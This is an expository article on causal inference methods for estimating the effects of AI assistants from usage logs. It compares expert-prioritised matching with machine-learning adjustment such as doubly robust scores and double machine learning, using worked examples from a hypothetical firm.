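# Estimating the effects of AI assistants from usage logs: expert-prioritised matching and machine-learning adjustment compared

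## Usage logs and the effect to be estimated

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot answer questions, draft text and write computer code. The companies that sell them, the employers that pay for them and the researchers who study them want to know whether using an assistant makes people finish more work, learn more, or feel better or worse. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial, which gives the assistant to people chosen by lot and withholds it from the rest. But trials are slow and expensive, and by the time anyone proposes one, many of the people concerned may have been using the assistant for months. Companies do have plenty of usage logs, which record who used a product, when and how. Analysts therefore often compare users with non-users in the logs, and adjust for differences between the two groups that existed beforehand. Either experts or machine-learning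 models can decide which of those differences matter most.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

A usage log is mostly a list of events. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, used about 152 million events from JetBrains programming software. Each entry held a device's identifier, the name of an action, the time and some metadata. The researchers used these entries to count actions such as typed characters and deletions, month by month, for 800 devices over two years. The daily records that GitHub supplies on its Copilot assistant similarly list a user's name, the date, the number of interactions the user started, and the lines of code added and deleted. Microsoft keeps audit records of who used its own Copilot, when and where, and which files the assistant drew on for its answer. Some employers can record much more detail. *When Less Is More* (2026) joins one company's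 log of the full text and time of every query to personnel and sales records.

Even a log that rich leaves out most of the reasons people have for doing things. It does not record why somebody opened the assistant, whether a deadline was close, or how good they were at the job to begin with. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that their data capture neither intent nor the task at hand. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) gives the example of a long session, which may come from a user who has built the tool deep into their work or from one who is struggling with it.

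Usage logs also miss most of the outcomes that matter, because these occur outside the assistant. The JetBrains study used typed characters as a rough proxy for productivity. The gap between what is logged and the outcome of interest is wider for wellbeing. More frequent requests for advice are a change in use, whereas lower satisfaction with one's friends is an outcome that researchers have to ask about. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) stresses this distinction. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, acknowledged in the June report of its Economic Index that it had been unable to see the assistant's impact outside user sessions, and began to link usage data to a survey, with about 9,700 respondents in the first linked sample.

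A log can even be wrong about who used an assistant. GitHub warns that the Copilot record lacks detailed activity for developers who switch off data collection in their editor, and the data also omit Copilot chat on GitHub's website. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses data from a company where the logs of two coding tools showed no use by 113 developers, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one piece of code labelled as AI-created. If the assistant helps, counting users as non-users raises the non-user group's results and makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

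### Defining the effect

For one worker in one week, Y(1) is the number of tasks she would finish if she adopted the assistant, and Y(0) is the number she would finish if she did not. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the assistant on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she either adopts the assistant or doesn't. This notation is valid only if her results do not depend on whether her colleagues adopt the assistant, which is doubtful in an office where one person's faster drafting adds to another's review queue.

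Since individual effects are out of reach, analysts aim at averages. Write D = 1 for people who receive the treatment, here adopting the assistant, and E for an average. Then:

- the average treatment effect, ATE = E(Y(1) − Y(0)), covers everyone;
- the average treatment effect on the treated, ATT = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1), covers only those who adopted.

The average treatment effect (ATE) and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) are both estimands, the exact quantities a study is designed to measure. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) recommend the ATE when a decision-maker is considering giving the treatment to everyone, and the ATT when the people already treated resemble everyone who is ever likely to be treated.

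The treatment must also be defined carefully, because being offered an assistant is different from using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which 17.9% of the customer-service agents who received an assistant never used it. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the effect of access, while the effect of use matters more to a worker deciding whether to use the assistant.

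### Ten thousand workers

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 workers, of whom 2,000 are heavy computer users who finish 20 tasks a week without help and 8,000 are light users who finish 10. The firm makes an assistant available, and half of the heavy users and a tenth of the light users adopt it. It adds exactly one task a week for anyone who uses it, so the ATE and the ATT are both 1.

| Computer use before adoption | Adopters | Others | Tasks a week, adopters | Tasks a week, others | Difference |
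|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Light | 800 | 7,200 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| All workers | 1,800 | 8,200 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 5.3 |

Comparing all adopters with everyone else gives a gap of 5.3 tasks (calculated before rounding the averages), more than five times the true effect. Heavy users make up 56% of the adopters but only 12% of the others, so the adopters would have finished 4.3 more tasks than the others even without the assistant. Comparing heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users removes this difference and gives the true effect of 1 task in both groups.

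Prior computer use is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both who adopts and how they fare. Young and Dillon found a similar pattern with a new Windows feature. The 4.5% of devices in their non-randomised sample that had the feature switched on had been used more often and more intensively in the preceding weeks. Heavier users have more chances to notice a new feature, and their devices have more chances to have problems.

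The two estimands would differ if the assistant helped some people more than others. Suppose it added 2 tasks for heavy users and half a task for light users. The ATE would be 0.8 because most of the workforce are light users, and the ATT would be about 1.3 because most adopters are heavy users. Two analysts could report these different figures from the same log and both be correct.

The within-group comparison works because two conditions hold. Let X be the covariates, the characteristics recorded before treatment. In this firm, the only covariate is whether a user is heavy or light. The propensity score, e(X) = P(D = 1 | X), is the probability of adopting given the covariates. It is 0.5 for a heavy user and 0.1 for a light one.

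Overlap requires this score to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of person. If the firm had blocked the assistant in its legal department, no lawyer could have adopted it, and the log would contain no evidence of its effect on them. Analysts can check overlap by estimating the scores. A common remedy is to drop people whose scores are too close to 0 or 1, though the estimate then describes only the people who remain. The ATT requires only that the score be below 1, because every adopter needs comparable people who did not adopt, but non-adopters do not need comparable adopters.

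Unconfoundedness, also known as selection on observables, is the harder condition. Among people with the same X, adoption must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without the assistant. I built this into the example. Suppose the heavy users who adopted had done so because of a coming deadline, which alone would have led them to finish two extra tasks that week. Comparing heavy users who adopted with those who didn't would then give an estimate of 3 instead of 1, and the log would look normal. Keele and Small (2019) point out in *Comparing Covariate Prioritization via Matching to Machine Learning Methods for Causal Inference* that observed data cannot verify the assumption.

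### Setting up the comparison as if it were a trial

The example assumed that everyone had a clear period before adoption and another after it. In a real log, adopters start on different days and non-adopters never start, so non-adopters have no "before" period. Epidemiologists face the same problem with prescription records and address it with target trial emulation. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe two steps, which are to write down the randomised trial that would answer the question and then to make the observational data follow its protocol as closely as the data allow. The central rule is that eligibility, assignment to a group and the start of follow-up must all occur at the same moment, called time zero.

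For an assistant, the trial might begin in a given week and include everyone on the payroll who has not used the assistant in the previous three months. Those who first use it that week form the treated group, and the other eligible workers form the comparison group. Time zero for both groups is the Monday of that week. Covariates come from the month before that Monday and outcomes from the two months after it. The analyst repeats this for each following week and pools the results. A worker who adopts the assistant in the tenth week serves as a comparison in the first nine trials and as a treated person in the tenth. Each trial compares starting in a given week with not starting in it, so later adopters stay in the comparison group of the earlier trials, which shrinks the measured gap if follow-up is long.

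The three-month rule excludes people who were already using the assistant, because a company's list of current users omits those who tried it and gave up. Research on hormone replacement therapy shows how this kind of omission can mislead. An observational study compared women already taking the therapy with women who were not, and suggested that it lowered the risk of heart disease. A later randomised trial found a higher risk. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, they found an increase much like the trial's. The first comparison had missed women who were harmed early on, because they had already dropped out of the group of current users.

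Sorting people by what they go on to do causes a related error. Some early studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, compared people who had taken them for more than four years with non-users, and one reported that the users had 77% lower odds of lung cancer (an odds ratio of 0.23). But patients had to survive for more than four years to be counted as users. A re-analysis that sorted patients only by whether they were starting the drug at the start of follow-up found no effect on cancer (a hazard ratio of 1.02), in line with the randomised trials.

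The JetBrains study shows how easily the same problem can arise in software logs. Its "AI users" were devices that had used the built-in assistant in every month from April to October 2024, and its non-users had not used it at all in two years. The researchers then traced both groups from October 2022. Typed characters grew by 587 a month among the users and by 75 among the non-users. A developer whose workload was rising through 2024 was more likely to open the assistant every month and therefore to be counted as a user. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat the division as descriptive and say that only experimental assignment could separate the explanations.

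No choice of time zero would remove the effect of the deadline in the example above. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment.

### Why later behaviour must stay out of the adjustment

A log contains far more data about people after they adopt an assistant than before. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls adjusting for variables measured after treatment (here, after adoption) "almost always a bad idea". There are two separate reasons to avoid it.

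The assistant may work through what people do after they adopt it. Suppose it saves time only through the messages people send to it. Non-adopters send none, so an analyst who holds the number of messages fixed is in effect estimating how much adopters gain if they send none either. That estimate is zero, even though the assistant does save adopters time.

To see the other problem, suppose the analyst classifies the 10,000 workers as heavy or light users by their activity in the month after adoption instead of the month before. Suppose 400 of the 800 light users who adopted now spend so long with the assistant that the log counts them as heavy users, although they still finish 11 tasks a week. The "heavy" adopters are then a mixture of 1,000 people who finish 21 tasks and 400 who finish 11, with an average of 18.1. The heavy non-adopters still finish 20. The assistant therefore appears to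 reduce heavy users' output by 1.9 tasks a week, while light users still show a gain of 1. Although the assistant has helped all 1,800 adopters, the estimate of the ATT, averaged over them, is −1.2.

The error arises because light users who reach the "heavy" class because of the assistant differ from users who were there all along. Randomisation would not have prevented it. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that if treatment affects the later variable, and that variable shares causes with the outcome, the adjusted comparison will generally show an association even when the treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome. A more sophisticated method of adjustment would not help either, since any method that compares users who are alike on the wrong variable will give the same −1.2.

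This problem occurs in published analyses of assistants. Anthropic (2026), in the March report of its Economic Index, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among conversations on the same narrow task, and about 4 after further controls for the model chosen, the type of use and the country. Anthropic reads this as consistent with people learning to use the assistant better, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who gave up are missing from the data. However, people choose their tasks and their model after signing up. If experience teaches them which tasks to bring, holding the task fixed removes part of the effect of that learning, which makes the 3-point and 4-point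 gaps hard to interpret.

### The same covariates, adjusted in two ways

With one covariate that takes two values, the analyst can simply compare adopters with non-adopters who have the same value. A real log can supply hundreds of covariates from the month before time zero, such as logins, hours of activity, job grade, team, past output and the other software a person uses. Almost no adopter matches a non-adopter on all of them, so the analyst needs a way to decide which differences to remove and which to tolerate. In expert-prioritised matching, people who know the work rank the covariates, and the analyst pairs adopters with non-adopters so that the groups agree most closely on the highest-ranked ones. Machine-learning adjustment uses flexible prediction models that include every covariate and estimate from the data how much each one counts.

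Keele and Small compared the two approaches and suggested using them together, experts first and algorithms second. If the results agree, they wrote, "little else need be done". This rule is attractive to an employer or researcher who has a usage log but no trial. Its safety depends on how often the two approaches give different results on real data, and on whether their agreement is any evidence about the deadlines, motives and skills missing from the log.

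## How expert-prioritised matching works

Experts first rank the covariates, and the analyst chooses a measure of distance between people. The analyst then tries to pair each adopter with a non-adopter who was similar before time zero, and sets aside the non-adopters who resemble no adopter. Nobody looks at the outcomes until the analyst has checked that the two groups are similar. The average difference in outcomes across the pairs estimates the ATT.

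### Ranking the covariates

The list of candidates includes everything that the log and the personnel records hold from before time zero. A covariate deserves a high rank if it differs between adopters and non-adopters and also predicts the outcome. Analysts are often tempted to look only at the difference between the groups, as Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing Variables for Observational Study Design using the Joint Variable Importance Plot*, point out. They combine the two. In a simple model with one covariate, the bias from ignoring it, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

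bias = r × d

where r is the covariate's correlation with the outcome among untreated people and d is the standardised mean difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the covariate's standard deviation. Suppose adopters have switched on far more optional software features than non-adopters (d = 0.8), but this hardly predicts how many tasks people finish (r = 0.05). They also finished somewhat more tasks last month (d = 0.3), which predicts this month's tasks well (r = 0.6). Ignoring the features produces a bias of 0.04 and ignoring last month's tasks a bias of 0.18, so the covariate with the smaller gap matters more.

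Some covariates affect adoption but not the outcome, such as an email inviting a random half of the offices to try the assistant. Liao and colleagues advise leaving such covariates out, because adjusting for them can magnify the bias from unrecorded confounders. Among people who received the email, it no longer explains who adopted, so unrecorded motives explain more of the remaining differences in adoption.

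Past values of the outcome are usually its best predictors. Zubizarreta, Paredes and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study*, followed Chilean pupils who moved from state primary schools to private secondary schools. Pupils' combined language and mathematics scores in 2004 correlated at 0.727 with their scores two years later, while family income correlated at 0.195. By analogy, matching should prioritise past output in a study of an assistant's effect on work, and past test scores in a study of learning. A study of wellbeing would prioritise earlier survey answers, which usage logs rarely contain. The trend in past values matters as well as their level, since a rising workload may lead a worker to adopt the assistant.

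For the hypothetical firm, a manager might write down the following list. The rules in the last column use tools explained below.

| Rank | Covariate, from before time zero | Rule for the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks finished in each of the last three months | Group averages within 0.05 standard deviations |
| 2 | Job role and grade | Identical within each pair |
| 3 | Hours of activity last month | Within half a standard deviation in each pair |
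| 4 | Office | Same number of people from each office in both groups |
| 5 | Tenure and use of other software | Group averages within 0.2 standard deviations |

The manager can check such a list against data, but not against the outcomes of the people in the study. Among fifty covariates that have nothing to do with output, one will correlate with it by chance. If adopters score higher on that covariate, the match will pick non-adopters who also score high and happen to have unusually good results. The comparison group then looks too productive, which makes the assistant's effect look too small. Liao and colleagues recommend estimating the correlations in a separate pilot sample. This can be 10–20% of the untreated people, whom the analyst then leaves out of the study, or older data, which a company with years of logs can easily use.

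### One adopter, two candidates

Suppose an adopter had 40 hours of activity last month and has been with the firm for 12 months. Candidate A had 41 hours and has 30 months of tenure, while candidate B had 30 hours and has 12 months of tenure. The standard deviations are 10 hours for activity and 12 months for tenure. Dividing each gap between the adopter and a candidate by that variable's standard deviation puts hours and months on one scale. The squared distance is the weighted sum of the squared results.

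| Candidate | Activity | Tenure | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, activity weighted fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 30 | 0.01 + 2.25 = 2.26 | 0.04 + 2.25 = 2.29 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 1.00 + 0 = 1.00 | 4.00 + 0 = 4.00 |

With equal weights, the analyst chooses B. If an expert judges activity much more important than tenure and gives it four times the weight, the analyst chooses A. Any weight above about 2.3 times that of tenure changes the choice. If the adopter later finishes 14 tasks a week, A finishes 13 and B finishes 10, the estimated effect from the pair is 1 task a week with A as the match and 4 with B.

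A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which equals the equal-weights version here if activity and tenure are uncorrelated. When covariates are correlated, it corrects for the overlap, so it does not double-count logins and hours of activity, which measure nearly the same thing.

With many adopters, the order of matching also matters. A "greedy" algorithm gives each adopter in turn the nearest non-adopter still available, and may take one whom a later adopter needed more. Optimal matching minimises the total distance over all pairs. In the firm of 10,000, with 1,800 adopters and 8,200 non-adopters, this requires computing up to 14.8 million distances. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) warns that such searches require a lot of computation with data on the scale of an online platform.

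### Tools for giving priority

A weight penalises a mismatch but does not rule it out. Exact matching rules it out. If the analyst requires identical job roles, an engineer is never paired with a lawyer. A caliper sets the largest gap allowed on a covariate. A 5-hour caliper on activity would have excluded candidate B whatever the weights.

Matching under these rules soon runs out of partners. Zubizarreta and colleagues point out that twenty yes-or-no covariates divide people into more than a million types. They tried coarsened exact matching, which groups each covariate's values into bands and pairs only people in the same band on every covariate. Their treated group was 1,907 pupils at not-for-profit schools. The method found partners for 3 of them with the software's default bands and for 21 with four bands for each continuous covariate.

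Fine balance is less strict than exact matching. The two groups must contain the same number of people from each office, but an adopter in London may be paired with a non-adopter in Leeds. Near-fine balance allows the counts to differ slightly. If working in London adds two tasks a week for everybody, the office mismatches under fine balance cancel when the analyst averages over the pairs. If it adds two tasks only for engineers, the analyst must balance combinations of office and role, not just each separately.

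Genetic matching uses an algorithm to choose the weights. It has nothing to do with genes, as Greifer notes in *Genetic Matching, from the Ground Up*. In the version that Diamond and Sekhon (2012) describe in *Genetic Matching for Estimating Causal Effects*, the algorithm tries perhaps a thousand sets of weights, matches the whole sample with each, and scores the resulting imbalance with a loss function. It then derives a new batch from the sets that scored best, and repeats. By default the loss is the worst imbalance on any covariate, so all covariates count equally. Analysts can change the loss function so that it compares matches on the high-priority covariates first and the others afterwards. The heart catheter study that Keele and Small re-analysed used this approach to prioritise eight covariates chosen by clinicians. The experts then decide what counts as a good match and the algorithm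 finds weights that produce one, so a large weight may only mean that a covariate was hard to balance.

Cardinality matching gives experts the most direct control. The analyst sets limits on imbalance in advance, and an integer-programming algorithm, which searches over yes-or-no choices, finds the largest set of pairs that respects them. Let a(t,c) be 1 if adopter t forms a pair with non-adopter c, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm solves:

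- maximise the sum of a(t,c), which is the number of pairs;
- use each person at most once;
- for each covariate k, keep the gap between the two groups' averages no larger than b(k).

The method uses the experts' knowledge to set the limits b(k). *Optimal Multilevel Matching in Clustered Observational Studies* (2014) gives the example of keeping every difference in averages within a tenth of a standard deviation while requiring perfect balance on the categories that best predict the outcome.

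In the Chilean data, cardinality matching paired each of the 1,907 treated pupils with an untreated pupil. Each group had 855 boys and 1,052 girls, and the two groups had the same number of pupils in each band of household income and parental education. On the remaining covariates, such as test scores and the number of books at home, the groups differed by at most 0.06 standard deviations.

These limits apply to the groups as a whole and don't determine who is paired with whom. Zubizarreta and colleagues therefore paired the same 3,814 pupils in two ways, once on all covariates and once on only the four earlier test scores. The average difference in later scores was 17.5 points both times because the groups had not changed. But the standard deviation of the differences within pairs fell from 105.5 points to 90.9 when they paired on test scores alone. They wanted this smaller spread because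 it makes a result less sensitive to hidden bias.

Theory also gives a reason to balance the groups directly. The error of nearest-neighbour matching generally shrinks more slowly than that of an ordinary average, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Wang and Zubizarreta (2019), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance*, prove that matching for balance by integer programming can achieve the faster rate under standard conditions, provided that some set of pairs satisfies the limits. Computer memory can be a problem in practice. *Applied comparison of large-scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* reports that cardinality matching left no covariate outside its preset limits, but in the full sample the researchers had to select covariates more strictly, using 717 instead of 1,237.

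### Checking balance with the outcomes hidden

After matching, the analyst computes the standardised mean difference again for every covariate. Keele and Grieve (2025), in *So Many Choices*, cite a rule of thumb that this difference should be below 0.20, and preferably below 0.10. For example, if adopters average 40 hours of activity and their matched partners average 37, with a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 0.30 and the match fails.

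Close pairs do not guarantee balanced groups. If every adopter's partner was 2 hours less active, each pair would look close, but the groups would differ by 0.20 standard deviations. Han and Pimentel (2024), in *MultiObjMatch*, recommend controlling group balance separately because small differences in the same direction can add up this way. Groups with equal averages can also differ, since a group of moderate users can have the same average activity as a mix of very heavy and very light users. A careful analyst therefore compares the groups' whole distributions of the most important covariates.

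When a match fails, the analyst changes a caliper or a limit and tries again. Published studies often don't report this step. Diamond and Sekhon looked at 23 applications of matching published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* between 2000 and August 2010. Only 11 reported any measure of balance, and only one reported it for every covariate used in the match.

Analysts can repeat the matching without biasing the estimate towards a result they would like, as long as the outcomes stay hidden. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, explain how bias can arise otherwise. Suppose the true effect is 1 task a week, and two equally defensible matches each give an estimate of 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of each other. Each match is right on average, but an analyst who runs both and reports the larger estimate will report 2 in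 three cases out of four. The reported estimate will average 1.5, so choosing between the results biases it upwards by 0.5 tasks a week.

The same argument applies to the ranking. In the worked match, moving activity above tenure changed the estimated effect from 4 tasks to 1, and an analyst who had seen both numbers could have given a plausible reason for either order. The experts should therefore write down the ranking, the balance limits and the rule for dropping people before anyone sees an outcome. Keeping outcomes from the analyst takes some organisation in a company, because the log stores them in the same tables as covariates. A colleague can give the analyst a copy of the log that ends at time zero and release the rest once the match is final.

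Analysts then estimate the effect by subtracting each partner's outcome from the adopter's and averaging the differences. They often add a regression on the matched data to remove any small remaining imbalances.

### Why matching on the propensity score alone is weaker

In the most common form of matching, the analyst estimates each person's propensity score, usually with a logistic regression, and pairs people whose scores are close. This reduces hundreds of covariates to one number without ranking them. With the true scores and a large enough sample, the covariates balance on average.

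People with equal propensity scores can be very different. A new engineer with high activity and a senior lawyer with low activity may both have had a 30% chance of adopting, and propensity-score matching treats them as a perfect pair. King and Nielsen compare the method to a trial that assigns everyone by coin flip, where the groups are alike on average but can differ by chance in any one sample. Matching on the covariates themselves resembles a trial that first pairs similar people and then flips a coin within each pair. The paired trial is more precise, and King and Nielsen cite data in which standard errors differed between the two designs by up to a factor of six.

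King and Nielsen also show that propensity-score matching can make balance worse. If one man and one woman adopted, and one man and one woman did not, the groups are perfectly balanced by sex. If one adopter and one non-adopter are then dropped at random, the remaining pair is a man and a woman half the time. Once propensity-score matching has made the groups roughly comparable, dropping more people according to their scores is close to dropping them at random. King and Nielsen tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each of which mixed a paired experiment, a coin-flip experiment and 50 untreated people unlike anyone treated. Propensity-score matching and Mahalanobis matching both discarded the 50 outsiders. As they discarded more people, only Mahalanobis matching separated the paired experiment from the less informative coin-flip one.

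This criticism has limits. Propensity-score matching reduces imbalance if the groups start very far apart, and King and Nielsen do not object to other uses of the score, such as weighting. Analysts can also combine the score with the tools above. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a study of sleep problems and cognitive decline, combined a propensity-score caliper with a Mahalanobis distance, near-fine balance and almost exact matching on selected covariates. However, King and Nielsen found that 94% of 230 applied articles used the simplest version, either alone or after exact matching on a few variables. Keele, O'Neill and Grieve found in *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark* (2020) that simple versions also did worst in a comparison with a trial of reflux surgery.

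Another weakness with an assistant's logs is that the score gives most influence to whatever predicts adoption, such as the number of optional features a person has switched on, even if it has little to do with output. An expert who knows that past output matters more can express this only by changing which covariates go into the regression.

### Benefits and costs

Advocates of the method value its open use of expert knowledge. A reader who thinks tenure should rank above activity can see the manager's list, object to it and ask for a new match. With a flexible prediction model, it is much harder to see which covariates drove the result. Advocates also value the blinding, which keeps the analyst's hopes from influencing the design.

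The method saves work when there are many outcomes, because the firm can match once and then compare the same pairs on tasks finished, errors and hours worked. On their larger datasets, Keele and Small found this approach much quicker than machine-learning methods, which they had to run again for each outcome. But a ranking made for one outcome may not suit another. Past output belongs at the top of the ranking in a study of productivity, but it may give little information about who was already lonely or tired.

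Prioritising some covariates usually worsens balance on others. In the worked match, choosing A matched activity to within an hour but left a tenure gap of 18 months. If most pairs had the same gap and longer-serving staff finish more tasks, the comparison group would be too productive and the estimate too low. Keele and Small note that prioritising does little harm when the low-ranked covariates were already well balanced.

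Strict limits also force the analyst to discard people. Suppose again that the assistant adds 2 tasks a week for heavy users and half a task for light users, so that the ATT for the 1,000 heavy and 800 light adopters is 1.3. If the firm had only 600 heavy users who had not adopted, 400 heavy adopters would have no partner. The effect among the remaining 1,400 adopters would be 1.1. That figure is correct for them, but it is no longer the ATT, and the group it applies to may be hard to describe. The analyst could instead use some non-adopters more than once, which keeps every adopter in the study but makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people.

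Discarding people also reduces precision. One-to-one matching of 1,800 adopters leaves at least 6,400 of the 8,200 non-adopters unused. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the standard error is about 28% larger than in a comparison using everybody, before counting any gain from closer pairing. Han and Pimentel's software lets the analyst see how much each additional exclusion improves balance and the closeness of pairs, but somebody still has to decide how many people to exclude.

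Finally, the experts may be wrong. A manager who has never noticed that use of other software predicts output will rank it last, even if years of logs show a strong relationship. King and Nielsen cite psychological research in which specialists overestimated their ability to control their own biases by more than non-specialists did. The problem remains if experts match pairs by hand instead of ranking covariates. *Learning covariate importance for matching in policy-relevant observational research* (2024) describes an algorithm that infers each covariate's importance from such pairs. Its tests use the experts' pairs as the correct answer, so they measure how closely the algorithm copies the experts, not whether the experts chose well.

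## How machine-learning adjustment works

Machine-learning adjustment replaces the manager's ranking with prediction models. One model predicts how much each worker would finish with and without the assistant, and another predicts how likely each worker was to adopt it. Either prediction can adjust for recorded differences between adopters and non-adopters, and most current methods use both.

### Predicting outcomes or predicting adoption

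For people with covariates X, an outcome model estimates μ1(X), their average outcome with the assistant, and μ0(X), their average outcome without it. Frank and Karim (2023), in *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst fits the model to the data, then makes two copies of the dataset, one with everyone marked as treated and one with everyone marked as untreated. The model predicts everyone's outcome in both copies, and the average difference estimates the ATE. For the ATT, the analyst subtracts the predicted outcome without the assistant from each adopter's actual outcome, and averages over the adopters.

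In the hypothetical firm of 10,000, a good model would predict 20 tasks a week for heavy users without the assistant and 21 with it, and 10 and 11 for light users, so both estimates would be 1. A plain linear regression might do worse, because it assumes that every extra hour of computer use adds the same amount to output. If output levels off among the busiest people, a regression fitted mostly to less busy non-adopters will overestimate what the busy adopters would have finished without help, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. This is misspecification bias, the error caused by handling the recorded confounders wrongly.

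Inverse-probability weighting uses the propensity score, e(X), instead of an outcome model. Each adopter gets a weight of 1/e(X), and each non-adopter gets 1/(1 − e(X)). Heavy users in the firm have a score of 0.5, so each heavy adopter counts as 2 people. Light users have a score of 0.1, so each light adopter counts as 10. After weighting, the 1,800 adopters represent 2,000 heavy and 8,000 light users, the same mix as the whole firm. Their weighted average is 13 tasks a week and the non-adopters' is 12, so the estimated ATE is 1 task a week.

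For the ATT, each adopter gets a weight of 1 and each non-adopter gets a weight of e(X)/(1 − e(X)). This makes the 8,200 non-adopters equivalent to 1,000 heavy and 800 light users, the same mix as among the adopters. One-to-one matching is also meant to produce this mix. Weighting does so without discarding anyone, but its estimates are wrong if the propensity model is wrong.

### The doubly robust score

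Analysts can protect themselves against an error in either model by combining the two. Let Y be a person's actual outcome and D be 1 for adopters and 0 for everybody else. Each person receives a score:

score = μ1(X) − μ0(X) + D(Y − μ1(X))/e(X) − (1 − D)(Y − μ0(X))/(1 − e(X))

The average of the scores estimates the ATE. The first two terms of each score give the effect the outcome model predicts, and the other terms correct that prediction by weighting the model's errors.

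An adopter might finish 21 tasks when the outcome model predicted 20 for her with the assistant and 18 without it, a predicted effect of 2. She finished one task more than predicted. Her propensity score is 0.25, meaning that only one in four people like her adopts, so the extra task counts four times and her score is 2 + 1/0.25 = 6. This score is not the assistant's effect on her. Other adopters like her will finish fewer tasks than predicted, and if the model is right, these errors cancel out in the average.

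If her propensity score were 0.01, her score would be 2 + 1/0.01 = 102, because she would represent a hundred similar people, almost none of whom adopted. In a study of 1,000 people, her score alone would add about 0.1 tasks to the estimated ATE. If she had finished 19 tasks instead of 21, her score would have been −98. Poor overlap is therefore a problem in practice long before a propensity score reaches 0 or 1, because a few people's good or bad weeks can determine the result.

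The estimator is "doubly robust" because it converges on the right answer as the sample grows if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. Suppose the outcome model for the firm ignores computer use and predicts the adopters' average of 16.6 tasks for everyone with the assistant and the non-adopters' average of 11.2 for everyone without it. This model alone gives a misleading effect of 5.3. With the correct propensity scores, the weighted errors are −3.6 tasks among adopters and 0.8 among non-adopters. The corrected estimate is 5.3 − 3.6 − 0.8, which comes to 1 when calculated from unrounded figures. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the propensity model gives everyone the same score. The outcome model's errors average zero among adopters and among non-adopters, so the weighted errors also average zero and the estimate stays right.

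In practice both models are somewhat wrong. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so halving both errors cuts the bias to a quarter. This makes it reasonable to use machine-learning models, which usually accept some bias in their predictions to make them more stable. However, both models use the same covariates, so neither can correct for a deadline that the log does not record.

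### Double machine learning and cross-fitting

Flexible models have another weakness, which is that they can memorise the people they learn from. Suppose the outcome model has memorised that the adopter above finished 21 tasks, and so predicts 21 for her. Her error is now zero and the correction disappears, even though 20 was the right prediction for people like her. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) deals with this by combining scores of the doubly robust kind with cross-fitting, which works as follows:

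1. Divide the people at random into, say, five groups.
2. Train the outcome and propensity models on four of the groups.
3. Use these models to predict outcomes and propensities in the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has predictions from models that never saw it.
5. Compute everyone's score from these predictions, and average the scores.

People whose results depend on each other, such as members of one team, should stay in the same group. Otherwise, a model could learn about a worker from her colleagues.

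Ahrens and colleagues tested both ingredients in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan, and the outcome was the household's net financial assets. They generated data with a true average effect of about $6,889, repeated the analysis 10,000 times, and used random forests for all the predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree sorts households by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one value for each final group.

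| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Average bias | Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | Yes | $595 | 83% |
| Weighting alone | Yes | $756 | 85% |
| Doubly robust | No | $142 | 91% |
| Doubly robust | Yes | $47 | 95% |

Combining the models mattered more here than cross-fitting, but cross-fitting can matter more in other cases. A second simulation used a design with random nudges towards treatment, where only 6 of the 200 recorded nudges had any influence. The models were boosted trees, which build each new tree to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 1,000 runs without cross-fitting and in 96% with it.

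The random division into groups also affects the result. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated the effect of a hospital admission on patients' own medical spending from 404 observations, five divisions gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median, with a standard error that accounts for the variation between divisions.

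Double machine learning also works for treatments that come in amounts, such as hours of use. The analyst predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the covariates, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and regresses the outcome differences on the treatment differences. Heavy users in the firm finish 20.5 tasks on average and have a 0.5 chance of adopting. A heavy user who adopts is 0.5 tasks above average and 0.5 above the expected rate of adoption, while one who does not is 0.5 below on both, so the slope between them is 1, which is the true effect.

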